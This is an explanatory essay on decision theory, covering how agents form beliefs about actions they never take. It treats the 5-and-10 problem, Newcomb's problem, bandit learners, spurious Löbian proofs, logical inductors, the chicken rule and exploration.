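# Beliefs about actions an agent never takes, and whether counterfactual beliefs must match them

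## What is a belief about an action one never takes?

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose among its options. According to most versions of the theory, the agent should take the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a measure of how good an outcome is, and an option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. To follow this rule, an agent needs an expected utility for every option, though it takes only one. Its other estimates are about actions it does not take, including some it never takes on any occasion.

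Such beliefs raise two problems. Standard probability theory leaves some of them without a value, and experience cannot correct a forecast whose condition never occurs. Philosophers have long argued about the first problem, mostly using examples from geometry and coin-tossing. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, encountered it again in the 2010s when they tried to specify ideal agents as programs that can reason about their own code.

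### A choice between 5 and 10 dollars

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses a small example called the 5-and-10 problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money, so it should obviously take the $10. The difficulty is that the agent can reason about its own decision procedure, as it can about any other part of the world, and so may find out which bill it will take.

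To reject the 5 for a reason, the agent has to compare what it expects from taking each bill. It therefore needs an expectation about taking the 5, even though a sensible agent never does so. If the agent already knows that it will take the 10, it should obviously still expect 5 dollars from taking the 5, but it is harder to say which of the agent's beliefs represents that expectation.

The usual place to look is conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. Textbooks compute it by the ratio formula:

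P(X | A) = P(X and A) / P(A)

The formula requires that P(A) be greater than 0, a condition Hajek states explicitly in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*. The conditional expectation E(U | a), or edt(a) for short, is the utility an agent expects given that it takes action a. It is the sum of the possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability given a.

Here are the probabilities of two agents facing the bills. One is still undecided. The other is certain that it will take the 10.

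| What happens | Undecided agent | Certain agent |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the 10, gets 10 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Takes the 5, gets 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Takes the 5, gets 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the 5, gets 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

For the undecided agent, the three rows about the 5 add up to 0.1. The probability of getting 5 given that it takes the 5 is therefore 0.1 / 0.1 = 1, so edt(5) = 5. By the same arithmetic, edt(10) = 10, so the agent has a reason to prefer the 10. For the certain agent, the same three rows add up to 0, and the formula gives 0/0.

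The rule P(X and A) = P(X | A) × P(A) avoids dividing by P(A), but it doesn't determine P(X | A) when P(A) = 0. As Myrvold (2014) points out in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, both sides are then 0 whatever value P(X | A) has. An agent certain not to take the 5 can put all its conditional probability on getting 5 if it does, so that edt(5) = 5. It can also put all of it on getting nothing, or on getting 1,000, without changing any entry in its column. If it expects 1,000, it has a strong reason to take the bill it is certain not to take. The reverse case is more worrying. An agent certain of taking the 5 can expect 0 from the 10, which makes the 5 look like the right choice, so a bad estimate can keep itself in place.

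The agent knows the rule of the game, that each bill is worth its face value, but the rule does not help when it is put as a statement the agent can give a probability to. For the 5, that statement is "either I do not take the 5, or I get 5". An agent certain that it will not take the 5 gives this statement probability 1, but it also gives probability 1 to "either I do not take the 5, or I get nothing". Both are true simply because the agent does not take the 5.

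Philosophers disagree about what the 0/0 means. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, notes that many treat the ratio formula as the definition of conditional probability, while others, most prominently Hajek, take conditional probability as basic and the formula as a fact about it that holds in most cases. If Hajek is right, the agent may have a sound belief about taking the 5 even though the formula gives no value for it. Myrvold thinks probabilities conditional on zero-probability propositions are for the most part "more trouble than they are worth", and that the theory works well without them. That may be true for a statistician, who can usually leave the quantity undefined, but an agent choosing between two bills has to evaluate both.

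### When would an agent be certain of its own action?

This matters mainly because an agent can sometimes be certain of what it will do. A computer program is physically part of the world it reasons about, so a good enough model of the world includes a model of the program. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment, where a sufficiently accurate description of the whole gives probability zero to every action the agent will not take. A person with settled habits is in roughly the same position. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, separates the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that decides. He grants that if the first knew exactly what the second would do, the expected reward of any alternative would be ill-defined. But he assumes that this knowledge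 is imperfect and every option has a probability above zero, because the deciding part may change slightly between being inspected and being run. This is a fair description of real machines, but it is less convincing for an idealized program studied as a piece of mathematics, which cannot change in this way.

Even there, an agent can be unsure of its action because it has not finished the calculation. The best-known account of this kind of doubt is the logical inductor, introduced in *Logical Induction* by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016). They start with someone who knows that a program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, but has not worked the digit out, which would take more thinking but no new observation. Ordinary probability theory rules out this doubt, because it requires anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 to be certain of everything that follows from it. Garrabrant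 and colleagues instead treat the probability of a mathematical sentence as the price of a share that pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true. Each day, a theorem prover adds to the stock of proved sentences, the prices change, and traders buy and sell. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a computable process for setting prices that no efficient trader exploits, where an efficient trader is roughly one whose strategy a computer can work out in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such processes exist, though they call their own algorithm impractical and note that many of its good properties appear only in the long run.

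Since "this program outputs 5" is also a mathematical sentence, a logical inductor can assign it a probability even when the program is the agent's own decision procedure. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) state a theorem that if the axioms do not refute a sentence, its probability stays above zero in the limit. The theorem does not protect the outputs a deterministic program did not give, because once the program has halted, suitable axioms refute them and their probabilities go to zero. But when the agent chooses, before the inductor has the proof, the untaken action may still have a positive probability, and the ratio formula can then compute an expectation conditional on it.

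### Undefined beliefs and untested ones

An action has zero probability if, at the time of choice, the agent is certain that it will not take the action. This is easily confused with a zero-frequency action, which the agent never takes, or takes in a vanishing share of repeated choices, whatever probability it gives the action beforehand.

Suppose an agent faces the two bills every morning. Each time, it assigns a probability of one in a million to taking the 5, all of it on the case in which the 5 turns out to be worthless. Its conditional expectation for the 5 is then well defined, but it is 0, which is wrong. After a thousand mornings of taking the 10, the agent has made no observation that counts against that expectation. Another agent takes the 5 on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. That is only seven times in the first million days, and the share shrinks towards zero, but the agent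 keeps getting evidence about the 5, at longer and longer intervals. "Vanishing share" therefore covers both beliefs the agent never tests and beliefs it tests slowly.

Conversely, an agent may be certain that it will not take the 5 and then take it because of a fault in its machinery. It then observes the result of an action for which the ratio formula gave it no expectation a moment earlier.

An undefined belief cannot be mistaken, and more data about the 10 will not give it a value, so the agent needs some rule that does. An untested belief already has a value, so the agent instead needs evidence for it or some reason to trust it without evidence.

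### Supposing that one acts otherwise

Conditional expectation is only one candidate for the estimate an agent needs. It answers the question "What should I expect, given that I take the 5?", which is about what the action would be evidence for. "What would I get if I were to take the 5?" seems to be a different question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. If one toss lands heads, that is evidence that the next will too, but it doesn't cause the next to land heads.

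The answer to the question about what would happen is a counterfactual expectation, written E(U | do(a)) or cdt(a). This is the utility an agent expects if it were to take a, by whatever rule it uses for such suppositions. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed an early rule in a 1972 letter, which was to weight each outcome by the probability of a statement of the form "if I were to do A, then S would hold". In the 5-and-10 problem, a natural rule is to change the action in one's model of the world and leave everything else unchanged, including the connection between bills and payments. That gives cdt(5) = 5 even for an agent certain of taking the 10. This result depends on the rule, and in 2014 Soares and Fallenstein held that no satisfactory general theory of such suppositions existed.

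Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the action with the highest conditional expectation. Causal decision theory (CDT) from here on means any theory that ranks actions by counterfactual expectations, whether these follow physical causes, logical dependence or something else. Most philosophers use the name only for the physical version, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Brian Hedden's proposal to rename the theory "counterfactual decision theory".

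For the bills, EDT and CDT agree as long as both expectations exist. The standard case where they disagree is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a large closed box and a small box that contains 1. It can take only the large box or take both. A reliable predictor has already put 10 in the large box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted the agent would take both.

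| | Prediction: large box only | Prediction: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the large box only | 10 | 0 |
| Takes both boxes | 11 | 1 |

Suppose the predictor is right 95 per cent of the time whichever choice the agent makes, the figure used in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Given that the agent takes only the large box, its expected payoff is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. Given that it takes both, its expected payoff is 0.05 × 11 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.5. EDT therefore favours taking only the large box, or "one-boxing". Physical CDT holds the contents of the box fixed, since nothing the agent does now can change them. If q is the probability that the large box is full, one-boxing is worth 10q and taking both is worth 10q + 1, so two-boxing is better by 1 whatever q is. One-boxers point out that they nearly always leave richer. Two-boxers reply that a friend who could see into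 the large box would advise taking both, whatever was in it. The dispute has continued for more than fifty years.

CDT in the broad sense need not recommend two-boxing. Soares and Fallenstein stress that two identical programs must act alike even if neither affects the other. If the predictor runs the agent's own calculation, a rule that accounts for such logical links will treat the prediction as changing with the choice, and so will value one-boxing at close to 10.

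The same belief is missing in Newcomb's problem when a physical-CDT agent is certain it will take both boxes and still thinks the predictor is 95 per cent likely to have been right. The large box is then full with probability 0.05, so cdt(both) and edt(both) are both 1.5. For one-boxing, cdt is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, but edt, which was 9.5 in the earlier example, is now undefined because the ratio formula divides by the probability of one-boxing, which is zero. The agent's 95 per cent applies only to the case in which it takes both boxes, so its probabilities are consistent with a predictor that recognises every one-boxer and with one that recognises none. The two theories still agree about the value of taking both boxes, but whether they disagree about one-boxing depends on the probability that the large box is full given that the agent one-boxes, which the agent's beliefs don't specify.

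How can an agent define conditional expectations for actions to which it gives probability zero? And must its counterfactual expectations equal its conditional ones, both for actions it sometimes takes and for those it never takes?

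## How can a wrong belief about an untaken action keep itself in place?

If an agent's estimate of the 10 is low enough, the agent won't take it and so won't learn its actual value. This kind of error can persist both in a simple learner that has no model of itself and in a program that can read its own code, though for partly different reasons.

### A learner that stops looking

Suppose one option gives a reward of 5 every day and another gives 10. A learner estimates each option's reward, always takes the option with the higher estimate, and revises an estimate only after taking that option. It starts with a correct estimate of 5 for the first option and a wrong estimate of 3 for the second, perhaps because someone misinformed it. It takes the first option, receives 5, and has no reason to change either estimate. After 1,000 days it has received a total of 5,000 instead of 10,000, and it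 still expects 3 from the second option.

Only a pessimistic error lasts in this way. If the learner had expected 30 from the second option, it would have taken it, received 10 and corrected its estimate. The pessimistic estimate must also be lower than what the first option really pays. A learner that expects 7 from the second option and 8 from the first will soon find that the first pays only 5, and switch.

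Computer scientists call such a learner greedy, and they call these repeated choices bandit problems, after slot machines. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, give a standard example with random payoffs. Each of two options pays 1 or 0 with a fixed probability, and the learner begins by trying each once. If the better option pays 0 and the other pays 1, the learner never tries the better one again. Its average for the worse option may fall, but the first success keeps that average above 0, where its average for the better option remains.

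A longer trial period makes the accident rarer, but *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) shows that no fixed number of trials rules it out. If the better option pays 90 per cent of the time and the other pays 50 per cent, the learner is stuck after one trial of each with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. After three trials of each, the probability that the better option has failed every time and the other has paid at least once is 0.001 × 0.875, or about 0.0009. The greedy rule fails because the learner sees only the payoff of the option it takes. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) points out that the same rule would amount to ordinary statistical fitting if the learner saw every option's payoff in every round.

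A learner can also correct its wrong belief if it knows how the payoffs are related. If it knows that the two options together pay 15, it can infer from receiving 5 from the first that the second pays 10. Slivkins and colleagues turn this into a general condition using decoys. A decoy is a possible assignment of payoffs in which an option that is actually inferior keeps its true value but is the best option. For the learner above, "5 and 3" is a decoy for "5 and 10", unless the learner knows something that rules it out.

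Their theorem covers finite sets of possible assignments with noisy payoffs. Without a decoy, the greedy learner's expected total loss grows only logarithmically with time. If there is a decoy, a learner that starts with a single sample of each option has some chance, possibly very small, of taking the inferior option forever. A wrong belief can therefore last if it agrees with everything the agent will see while acting on it.

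### Wrong beliefs about other players

In a game, the missing information is often how another player would respond. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is the best one given that player's beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. They can be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes. Nash equilibrium, the standard concept, is stricter because it requires correct beliefs about those responses too.

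*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives an example about inflation. A policy maker chooses high or low inflation, and a representative consumer then chooses high or low unemployment. The policy maker gets 2 for low unemployment and 1 for low inflation. The consumer always chooses low unemployment, so low inflation would bring 3. But the policy maker believes that low inflation causes high unemployment, and so expects only 1 from it. High inflation brings 2, as the policy maker expects. (The paper prints 1 for this outcome, but the payoffs it lists add up to 2.) The policy maker therefore keeps inflation high and never sees what the consumer would do if it were low.

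The economist Robert Lucas warned of the opposite error, in which a government adopts a bad policy because it expects too much of it. That government will eventually see the bad results.

Patience can lead an agent to test its belief, but does not guarantee that it will. Fudenberg and Levine simulate an agent choosing between a familiar option worth 0 and a new one that yields 1 or -1. The agent takes into account what it could learn, and values a payoff in the next period at 90 per cent of the same payoff now. If it expects -0.5 from the new option, it never tries it, even when the true average is 0.5. If it expects -0.2 and the true average is 0.2, it does try the new option, and spends about half its time on it, with later periods given less weight. An agent can thus reason correctly about the value of information and still keep a false belief for ever, because it expects to lose more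 by testing the belief than it would gain from what it learned.

Here too, the agent may be able to work out the answer without trying the action. A policy maker who knows what the consumer wants can predict the consumer's response to low inflation. In *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999) develop a stricter version of the equilibrium in which players use what they know about each other's payoffs.

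Fudenberg and Levine also find signs of these errors in laboratory experiments on ultimatum bargaining, where one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can only accept or refuse. Proposers earned less than they would have with different offers, but they could have learned this only by trying those offers. Their losses were three to five times as large as those that responders knowingly took by refusing money. This fits the theory, although a proposer who preferred an even split would show the same loss.

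### An agent certain that it takes the 5

A greedy learner that knew enough about the payoffs would not get stuck. But Jessica Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* describes an agent that can know exactly what each bill is worth and still take the $5 instead of the $10. The agent follows evidential decision theory (EDT), lives in a deterministic world and knows its own source code. If its world model assigns probability 1 to taking the $5, then edt(10), its expected payoff conditional on taking the $10, is undefined, and its procedure may return any number for it. If that number is below 5, the agent takes the $5, which makes its model correct.

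The outcome depends on the probability that the model gives to taking the 10. In the table, 0 stands in for the arbitrary numbers.

| Probability of taking the 10 | edt(5) | edt(10) | Action | Does the model fit the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | arbitrary, say 0 | takes the 5 | yes |
| 0.001 | 5 | 10 | takes the 10 | no |
| 1 | arbitrary, say 0 | 10 | takes the 10 | yes |

Every probability strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same result as 0.001. The agent takes the 10, so the model should have given that action probability 1. Only the first and last rows are fixed points, meaning states in which the agent's beliefs lead to the action they predict. Taylor calls the bad fixed point "extremely unstable" because any nonzero probability of taking the 10 makes both estimates correct. But an agent already in that state assigns that action probability 0, so its experience keeps confirming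 its prediction. Taylor's remedy, the conditional oracle, relies on the instability.

This account leaves out how the agent's model can contain the agent. If the agent predicted itself by running a copy of itself, the copy would have to run another copy, and so on without end. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this regress with an oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Given a program and a number p, the oracle answers whether the program returns 1 with probability greater than p. It must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

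The random answers deal with a version of the liar paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether the program will return 1 with probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Any definite answer would be wrong, because a yes would make the program return 0 and a no would make it return 1. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that there is an oracle that meets these conditions for all such questions.

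More than one such oracle can exist. The conditions apply only to programs that are certain to halt and return 0 or 1, and this restriction allows the bad fixed point. Taylor suspected, but had not checked, that the natural way to ask an ordinary reflective oracle a conditional question would leave the answer arbitrary when the condition has probability zero. One simple way to ask such a question shows why.

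Suppose a program simulates the world, including the agent, repeatedly until the agent takes the 10 in some run. The program then returns 1 with probability equal to the payoff divided by 10. Since the 5 is worth one half on this scale, the agent asks the oracle whether the program returns 1 with probability greater than one half, and takes the 10 if the oracle says yes. If the oracle says no, the agent takes the 5 in every run, so the program never halts and the oracle's answer violates no condition. If the oracle says yes, the agent takes the 10, the program returns 1, and the answer is correct. Both answers are therefore consistent. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that, for any set of questions, one can fix the answers to all other questions arbitrarily and still have an oracle that is correct on the set.

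The agents that Fallenstein and colleagues construct follow physical CDT and do not have this problem. To evaluate an action, such an agent considers a program in which that action replaces its own output. The program halts no matter what the agent really does, so the oracle has to answer correctly. In their example, one action pays 20 dollars and the other pays 15, and the agent chooses the one that pays 20.

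### A proof that the 10 pays nothing

An agent can also reach the bad fixed point by valid logical reasoning, without using probabilities. Benja Fallenstein was the first to point this out, according to *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, and the versions discussed here choose by proving what follows from each action.

Demski and Garrabrant use an agent that has its own source code and the world's. The world pays the agent the value of the bill it takes, 5 or 10. For a fixed time, the agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Surprisingly, if the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the 5.

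The reason is Löb's theorem, a result about formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Suppose a system can prove that if a statement P has a proof, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that":

□(□P → P) → □P

If a system could prove "If P has a proof, then P is true" for every statement P, it could also prove every statement, including false ones. This holds even though the principle sounds like something a reliable system should accept.

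Now let P be "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof that the agent's search will reach.
2. The agent finds the proof, compares 5 with 0, and takes the 5.
3. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the 10. In formal logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. The system can go through steps 1 to 4 itself, since it has the code of both the agent and the world.
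6. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. With enough time the agent finds it and takes the 5.

The agent has not proved anything false. It can also prove "if I take the 10, I get 10" from the code of the world alone, and both statements about the 10 are true because the agent does not take it. It acts on the other, useless statement because its rule looks only for a proof that favours the 5. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, traces the error to using logical implication to express what would happen, because implication does not always express this. Searching for longer does not help this agent, because it makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

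To move from step 1 to step 2, the agent must know something about its own search, because a proof may exist without the agent finding it in time or acting on it. Benson-Tilsen studies agents that know the order of their search and use the first payoff they can prove for each action. By his theorem, an agent that first checks whether taking the 5 yields 5 and taking the 10 yields 0 will take the 5. With the same bills and the same logic, an agent that starts by checking whether taking the 10 yields 10 will take the 10.

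Demski and Garrabrant concede that their agent's rule treats the two bills unequally, since only a proof in favour of the 5 can change its default choice. An agent that treated them equally could look for any proof about both bills, shortest first, and act on the first one it found. It would take the 10 here, because the proof that each bill pays its face value is very short. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows how this can fail. If the world runs a long computation before paying out the 10, the ordinary proof has to follow the computation, which makes it longer. The spurious proof can leave the computation out, since it shows that the agent never reaches it. The more complicated the world, the more likely the agent is to find the spurious proof first.

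### Bets that never settle

A logical inductor may not find out what the 10 pays, even though it can assign probabilities to statements without a proof and learns from the results of past computations. Garrabrant (2017) shows this in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, and names the first obstacle "untaken actions are not observable".

On each day n, an agent Aₙ chooses 5 or 10. Its utility is Uₙ = Aₙ/10, so the 5 is worth 0.5 and the 10 is worth 1. The agent uses the inductor's expectations on that day, Eₙ:

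Aₙ = 5 if Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) > Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10), and Aₙ = 10 otherwise.

Garrabrant constructs a logical inductor with which the agent settles on the 5 rather than the preferable 10. An inductor's probabilities are prices in a market of traders. In this market, one trader starts with most of the money and spends it on conditional contracts, which are bets that lapse if their condition is not met. Its purchases push the expectation given the 5 to about 0.5 and the expectation given the 10 to about 0, so the agent takes the 5. The trader's bets about the 5 were accurate and its bets about the 10 lapse, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day. Traders who value the 10 more highly have too little money to move the price, and they cannot earn more by being right, because their bets lapse too.

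This is compatible with the rule that no efficient trader may exploit a logical inductor. Suppose that on day n the inductor gives probability 1/n² to "the agent takes the 10", and the same probability to "the agent takes the 10 and gets nothing". Its conditional probability that the agent gets nothing, given that it takes the 10, is then 1. A trader can profit by selling shares in the second statement, which are worthless, but the price falls so fast that even a trader who stakes all its money every day from day 2 onwards will never more than double it. Both probabilities approach their correct value, 0, but the conditional probability, which is their ratio, wrongly stays at 1.

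Garrabrant shows that a logical inductor may behave this way, not that every one will. In a reply to the post, Sam Eisenstat says that such an analysis resembles a worst-case analysis, because the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to study precisely. He also thinks this example can be fixed. If the inductor's probabilities respect the rules of propositional logic and give probability 1 to everything already proved, the agent will take the 10, because it can prove what each bill pays. But the example stands for harder problems, in which the agent cannot prove what an action leads to and has to generalise from experience.

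Another commenter suggested giving other traders enough money to keep the market's probability for each action above some minimum. Eisenstat replied that this would not be enough. The rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the 10, whatever probability the market assigns to that action.

### What would correct the error?

Each of these agents passes over the 10 because of a low estimate, and so avoids the event that could count against that estimate. But the agents need different corrections. If the greedy learner is forced to take its second option once, it receives 10. If it weights its old estimate and the new payoff equally, its average becomes 6.5, which is more than 5, and it takes that option from then on. The logical inductor also needs results, but probably more than one, because each result takes only some of the money from the trader that keeps the estimate low.

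Taylor's agent already knows the payoff from each bill, so it needs no new observation. It could use that knowledge if it gave taking the 10 any positive probability. Past payoffs would not help it, because they cannot give 0/0 a value. They would not help the agent that searches for proofs either, since it considers only what it can prove about the present choice. Making that agent unsure of its situation doesn't help much. Demski and Garrabrant note that if it is 95 per cent certain that it faces the two bills, the usual problem can arise within that 95 per cent.

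A bad counterfactual can survive in two ways. It can cut off the feedback that would correct it, or it can help make itself true. The greedy learner, the policy maker and the logical inductor all lack feedback and are wrong about what they would get from the action they don't take. Taylor's agent correctly predicts that it will take the 5, and the proof-based agent proves a true statement, but both are right only because of the choices they then make.

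## Can an agent avoid giving any action probability zero?

Never ruling out an action seems to fix the errors of both Taylor's agent and the greedy learner. An agent can do this in its beliefs, by never being certain which action it will take, or in its behaviour, by occasionally taking an action that looks worse.

### Does a deliberating agent have probabilities for its own acts?

Some philosophers think an agent should have no probabilities for its options while choosing among them. The best-known defenders are Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, whose slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) discusses two of their arguments.

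One argument starts from the idea that we can infer a person's probabilities from the odds at which they will bet. Suppose the agent facing the two bills can buy a ticket that pays S dollars if it takes the 5. Buying the ticket and taking the 5 leaves it with 5 + S minus the ticket's price, which beats 10 whenever the price is below S − 5. It will therefore pay up to 5 dollars for a 10-dollar ticket and up to 95 for a 100-dollar ticket, and it will refuse a 4-dollar ticket at any price. Treating these as ordinary bets, we would infer probabilities of 0.5, 0.95 and 0 for taking the 5. Because the agent controls the outcome, we can learn from its bets what it stands to gain, but not how likely it thought the action was. The other argument is that such probabilities would be useless, because the agent does not need them to decide.

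Rabinowicz finds the case unconvincing. James Joyce, who defends physical CDT, objects that the betting argument relies on a faulty account of how to measure belief. The ticket is a bad way to measure the agent's belief about a choice because it changes that choice, but the agent may still have such a belief. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, answers a longer list of arguments and suggests many uses for an agent's probabilities for its own actions. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, admires his rebuttals but thinks he misses the most plausible version of the view he opposes.

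In the bills example, the argument from uselessness is right that the size of the probability of taking the 5 makes no difference to edt(5). But the probability isn't useless, because the ratio formula is defined only if that probability exists and is above 0. If Spohn and Levi are right, the formula gives no value for any option, including the one the agent is about to take. EDT would then need another source for all its conditional expectations.

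Rabinowicz distinguishes this strong thesis from a weaker one, that an agent gives none of its options a probability of 0 or 1 while choosing. EDT needs exactly this weaker thesis, but Levi replies in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that it is false as Rabinowicz states it. Even if it were true of every rational agent, a designer would still have to work out how a program that can read its own code could satisfy it.

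### Giving zero only to what has been refuted

A more general principle is to give probability zero only to possibilities that evidence or proof has ruled out. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) traces a version of it to Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory that agrees with the observations. An agent that is still thinking has not refuted any of its options, so it would give each of them some probability. In a comment on Nisan's *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, one reader argues that a good decision theory should need no other source of doubt, since an agent that has not finished thinking may still find a good argument for any option. The logical inductor has this kind of doubt only until it has a proof of what the agent does.

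Meulemans and colleagues study agents that predict their own actions. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a "universe", which includes both what the agent does and what happens to it. The agent updates the hypotheses' weights by Bayes' rule and plans with the resulting conditional probabilities. Because the agent may consider an action that its own model assigns probability zero, Meulemans and colleagues assume that the model assigns every finite history a probability above zero. They call this assumption a "grain of uncertainty". It is easy to satisfy, because including one hypothesis in which everything happens at random is enough.

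The assumption gives edt(a) a value for every action, but the value may be inaccurate. Suppose the agent has only two hypotheses. In one, it always takes the 5 and gets 5. In the other, its actions are random and each bill pays 0, 1, 5 or 10 with equal probability. The agent takes the 10 only under the random hypothesis, so edt(10) = (0 + 1 + 5 + 10)/4 = 4, however little weight that hypothesis has. It can take the 5 under either hypothesis, so edt(5) is between 4 and 5. The agent therefore takes the 5, receives 5, and becomes more confident in the first hypothesis, which is true.

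Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions converge to the truth if the true universe is among its hypotheses. That condition holds here, but the theorem covers only the history that actually happens, in which the agent never takes the 10. If the agent had more hypotheses, they could include some in which it takes the 10 and gets 10, and edt(10) would then depend on their weight relative to that of the random hypothesis. So the agent's initial weights still determine what it expects from the action it does not take.

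### Taking any action one can prove one will not take

The chicken rule keeps an agent from proving what it will not do. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, describes an agent that has its own code and the world's, and can consult an oracle that tells it whether a statement has a proof. It chooses in three steps:

1. If there is a proof that it will not take some action, it takes that action.
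2. Otherwise, for each action, it finds a payoff that provably follows from taking it.
3. It takes the action with the highest payoff.

Slepnev calls step 1 "playing chicken with the universe" and credits the rule to Vladimir Nesov. The agent never has to act on the rule if its proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. If the system proved that the agent does not take the 10, the agent would take the 10, and the system would have proved something false.

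The rule also blocks the spurious proof that the 10 pays nothing. As before, the system can prove that if the agent takes the 10, it gets 10. If the system could also prove that the agent gets 0 by taking the 10, it could prove that the agent does not take the 10, and step 1 would apply. A sound system therefore proves only the correct payoff for each bill, and the agent takes the 10. Slepnev uses the same argument to show that the agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. In general, the agent takes the action that its system proves to be best, if there is one. When the system cannot prove any payoff for some action, the agent has no answer.

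Benson-Tilsen dislikes the rule because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and he doubts that it would keep the rule if it could rewrite its code. Yet he proves that, for his agents with a known search order, the only kind of search that always finds the best action is one that begins by checking whether each action yields the highest payoff imaginable. A spurious proof would then draw the agent to the action it had proved it would not take, much as step 1 does. A reader of *Musings on Exploration*, a critical essay on such rules, suggests that the agent might keep the rule because it could see that it would otherwise be unable to reason about the alternatives to what it does.

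A probabilistic agent could follow a rule of taking any action to which it assigns probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical theories, this rule may secure only an infinitesimal probability, which is above zero but smaller than every positive real number. Designers of agents based on logical inductors instead make the agent take an action once it is sufficiently certain that it will not. Such an agent sometimes takes the 5, whereas a sound agent using the chicken rule never carries out its threat.

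### Exploring at random

Epsilon-exploration is the simplest way to make an agent try every action. The agent usually takes the action that looks best, but with a small probability ε it takes another one. Every action then has a positive probability, so the agent keeps trying each one. If payoffs do not drift and the trials are fair samples, the agent's average payoff for each action approaches the true average.

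With a constant ε, the agent keeps giving up reward to explore long after it has learned enough. It can reduce this loss by exploring less and less often, provided that the expected number of trials still grows without limit. A rate of 1/n on day n works, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, though only about as fast as the logarithm of n. At a rate of 1/n², the expected number of trials stays below 1.65, and an agent that decides each day independently will almost surely stop exploring at some point.

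The table shows what each rate means for an agent that normally takes the 10 and loses 5 dollars whenever it tries the 5.

| Chance of exploring on day n | Expected trials in a million days | Expected cost in dollars | Do trials go on for ever? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 50,000 | yes |
| 1/n | 14 | 72 | yes |
| 1/n² | 1.6 | 8 | no |

At a rate of 1/n, the agent gives up 72 dollars out of about 10 million and is still guaranteed to correct any wrong estimate of this kind eventually, but the correction can take a long time. If the greedy learner that wrongly expects 3 from an option worth 10 holds this estimate as firmly as if it rested on 100 observations, it needs 41 trials of that option before its average rises above the 5 it gets from the other one. With a constant rate of 0.01, that takes about 4,100 days, or eleven years. At a rate of 1/n, the expected number of trials reaches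 41 only after some 10¹⁷ days.

A second reader of Nisan's post asks why nearly all methods for bandit problems use exploration if it is only a hack. The reply is that a learner facing many rounds explores so it can use the results later. An agent that faces the two bills once has no later rounds, so its exploration serves only to define its conditional expectations. One could also calculate the limit of those expectations as ε shrinks to zero, without making any agent explore, but that requires a theory of such limits.

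### What an exploratory act is evidence of

Exploration gives edt(a) a value based on the occasions when the agent takes a, which may be unusual. Suppose a robot takes the 5 out of habit, and takes the 10 only when its arm slips. When the arm slips, the robot drops the bill 60 per cent of the time. Its conditional expectation for the 10 is then 0.4 × 10 = 4, so it goes on taking the 5. Further slips will only give the robot a more precise estimate of what it gets when its arm slips, and that estimate is wrong about what it would get by reaching for the 10 on purpose.

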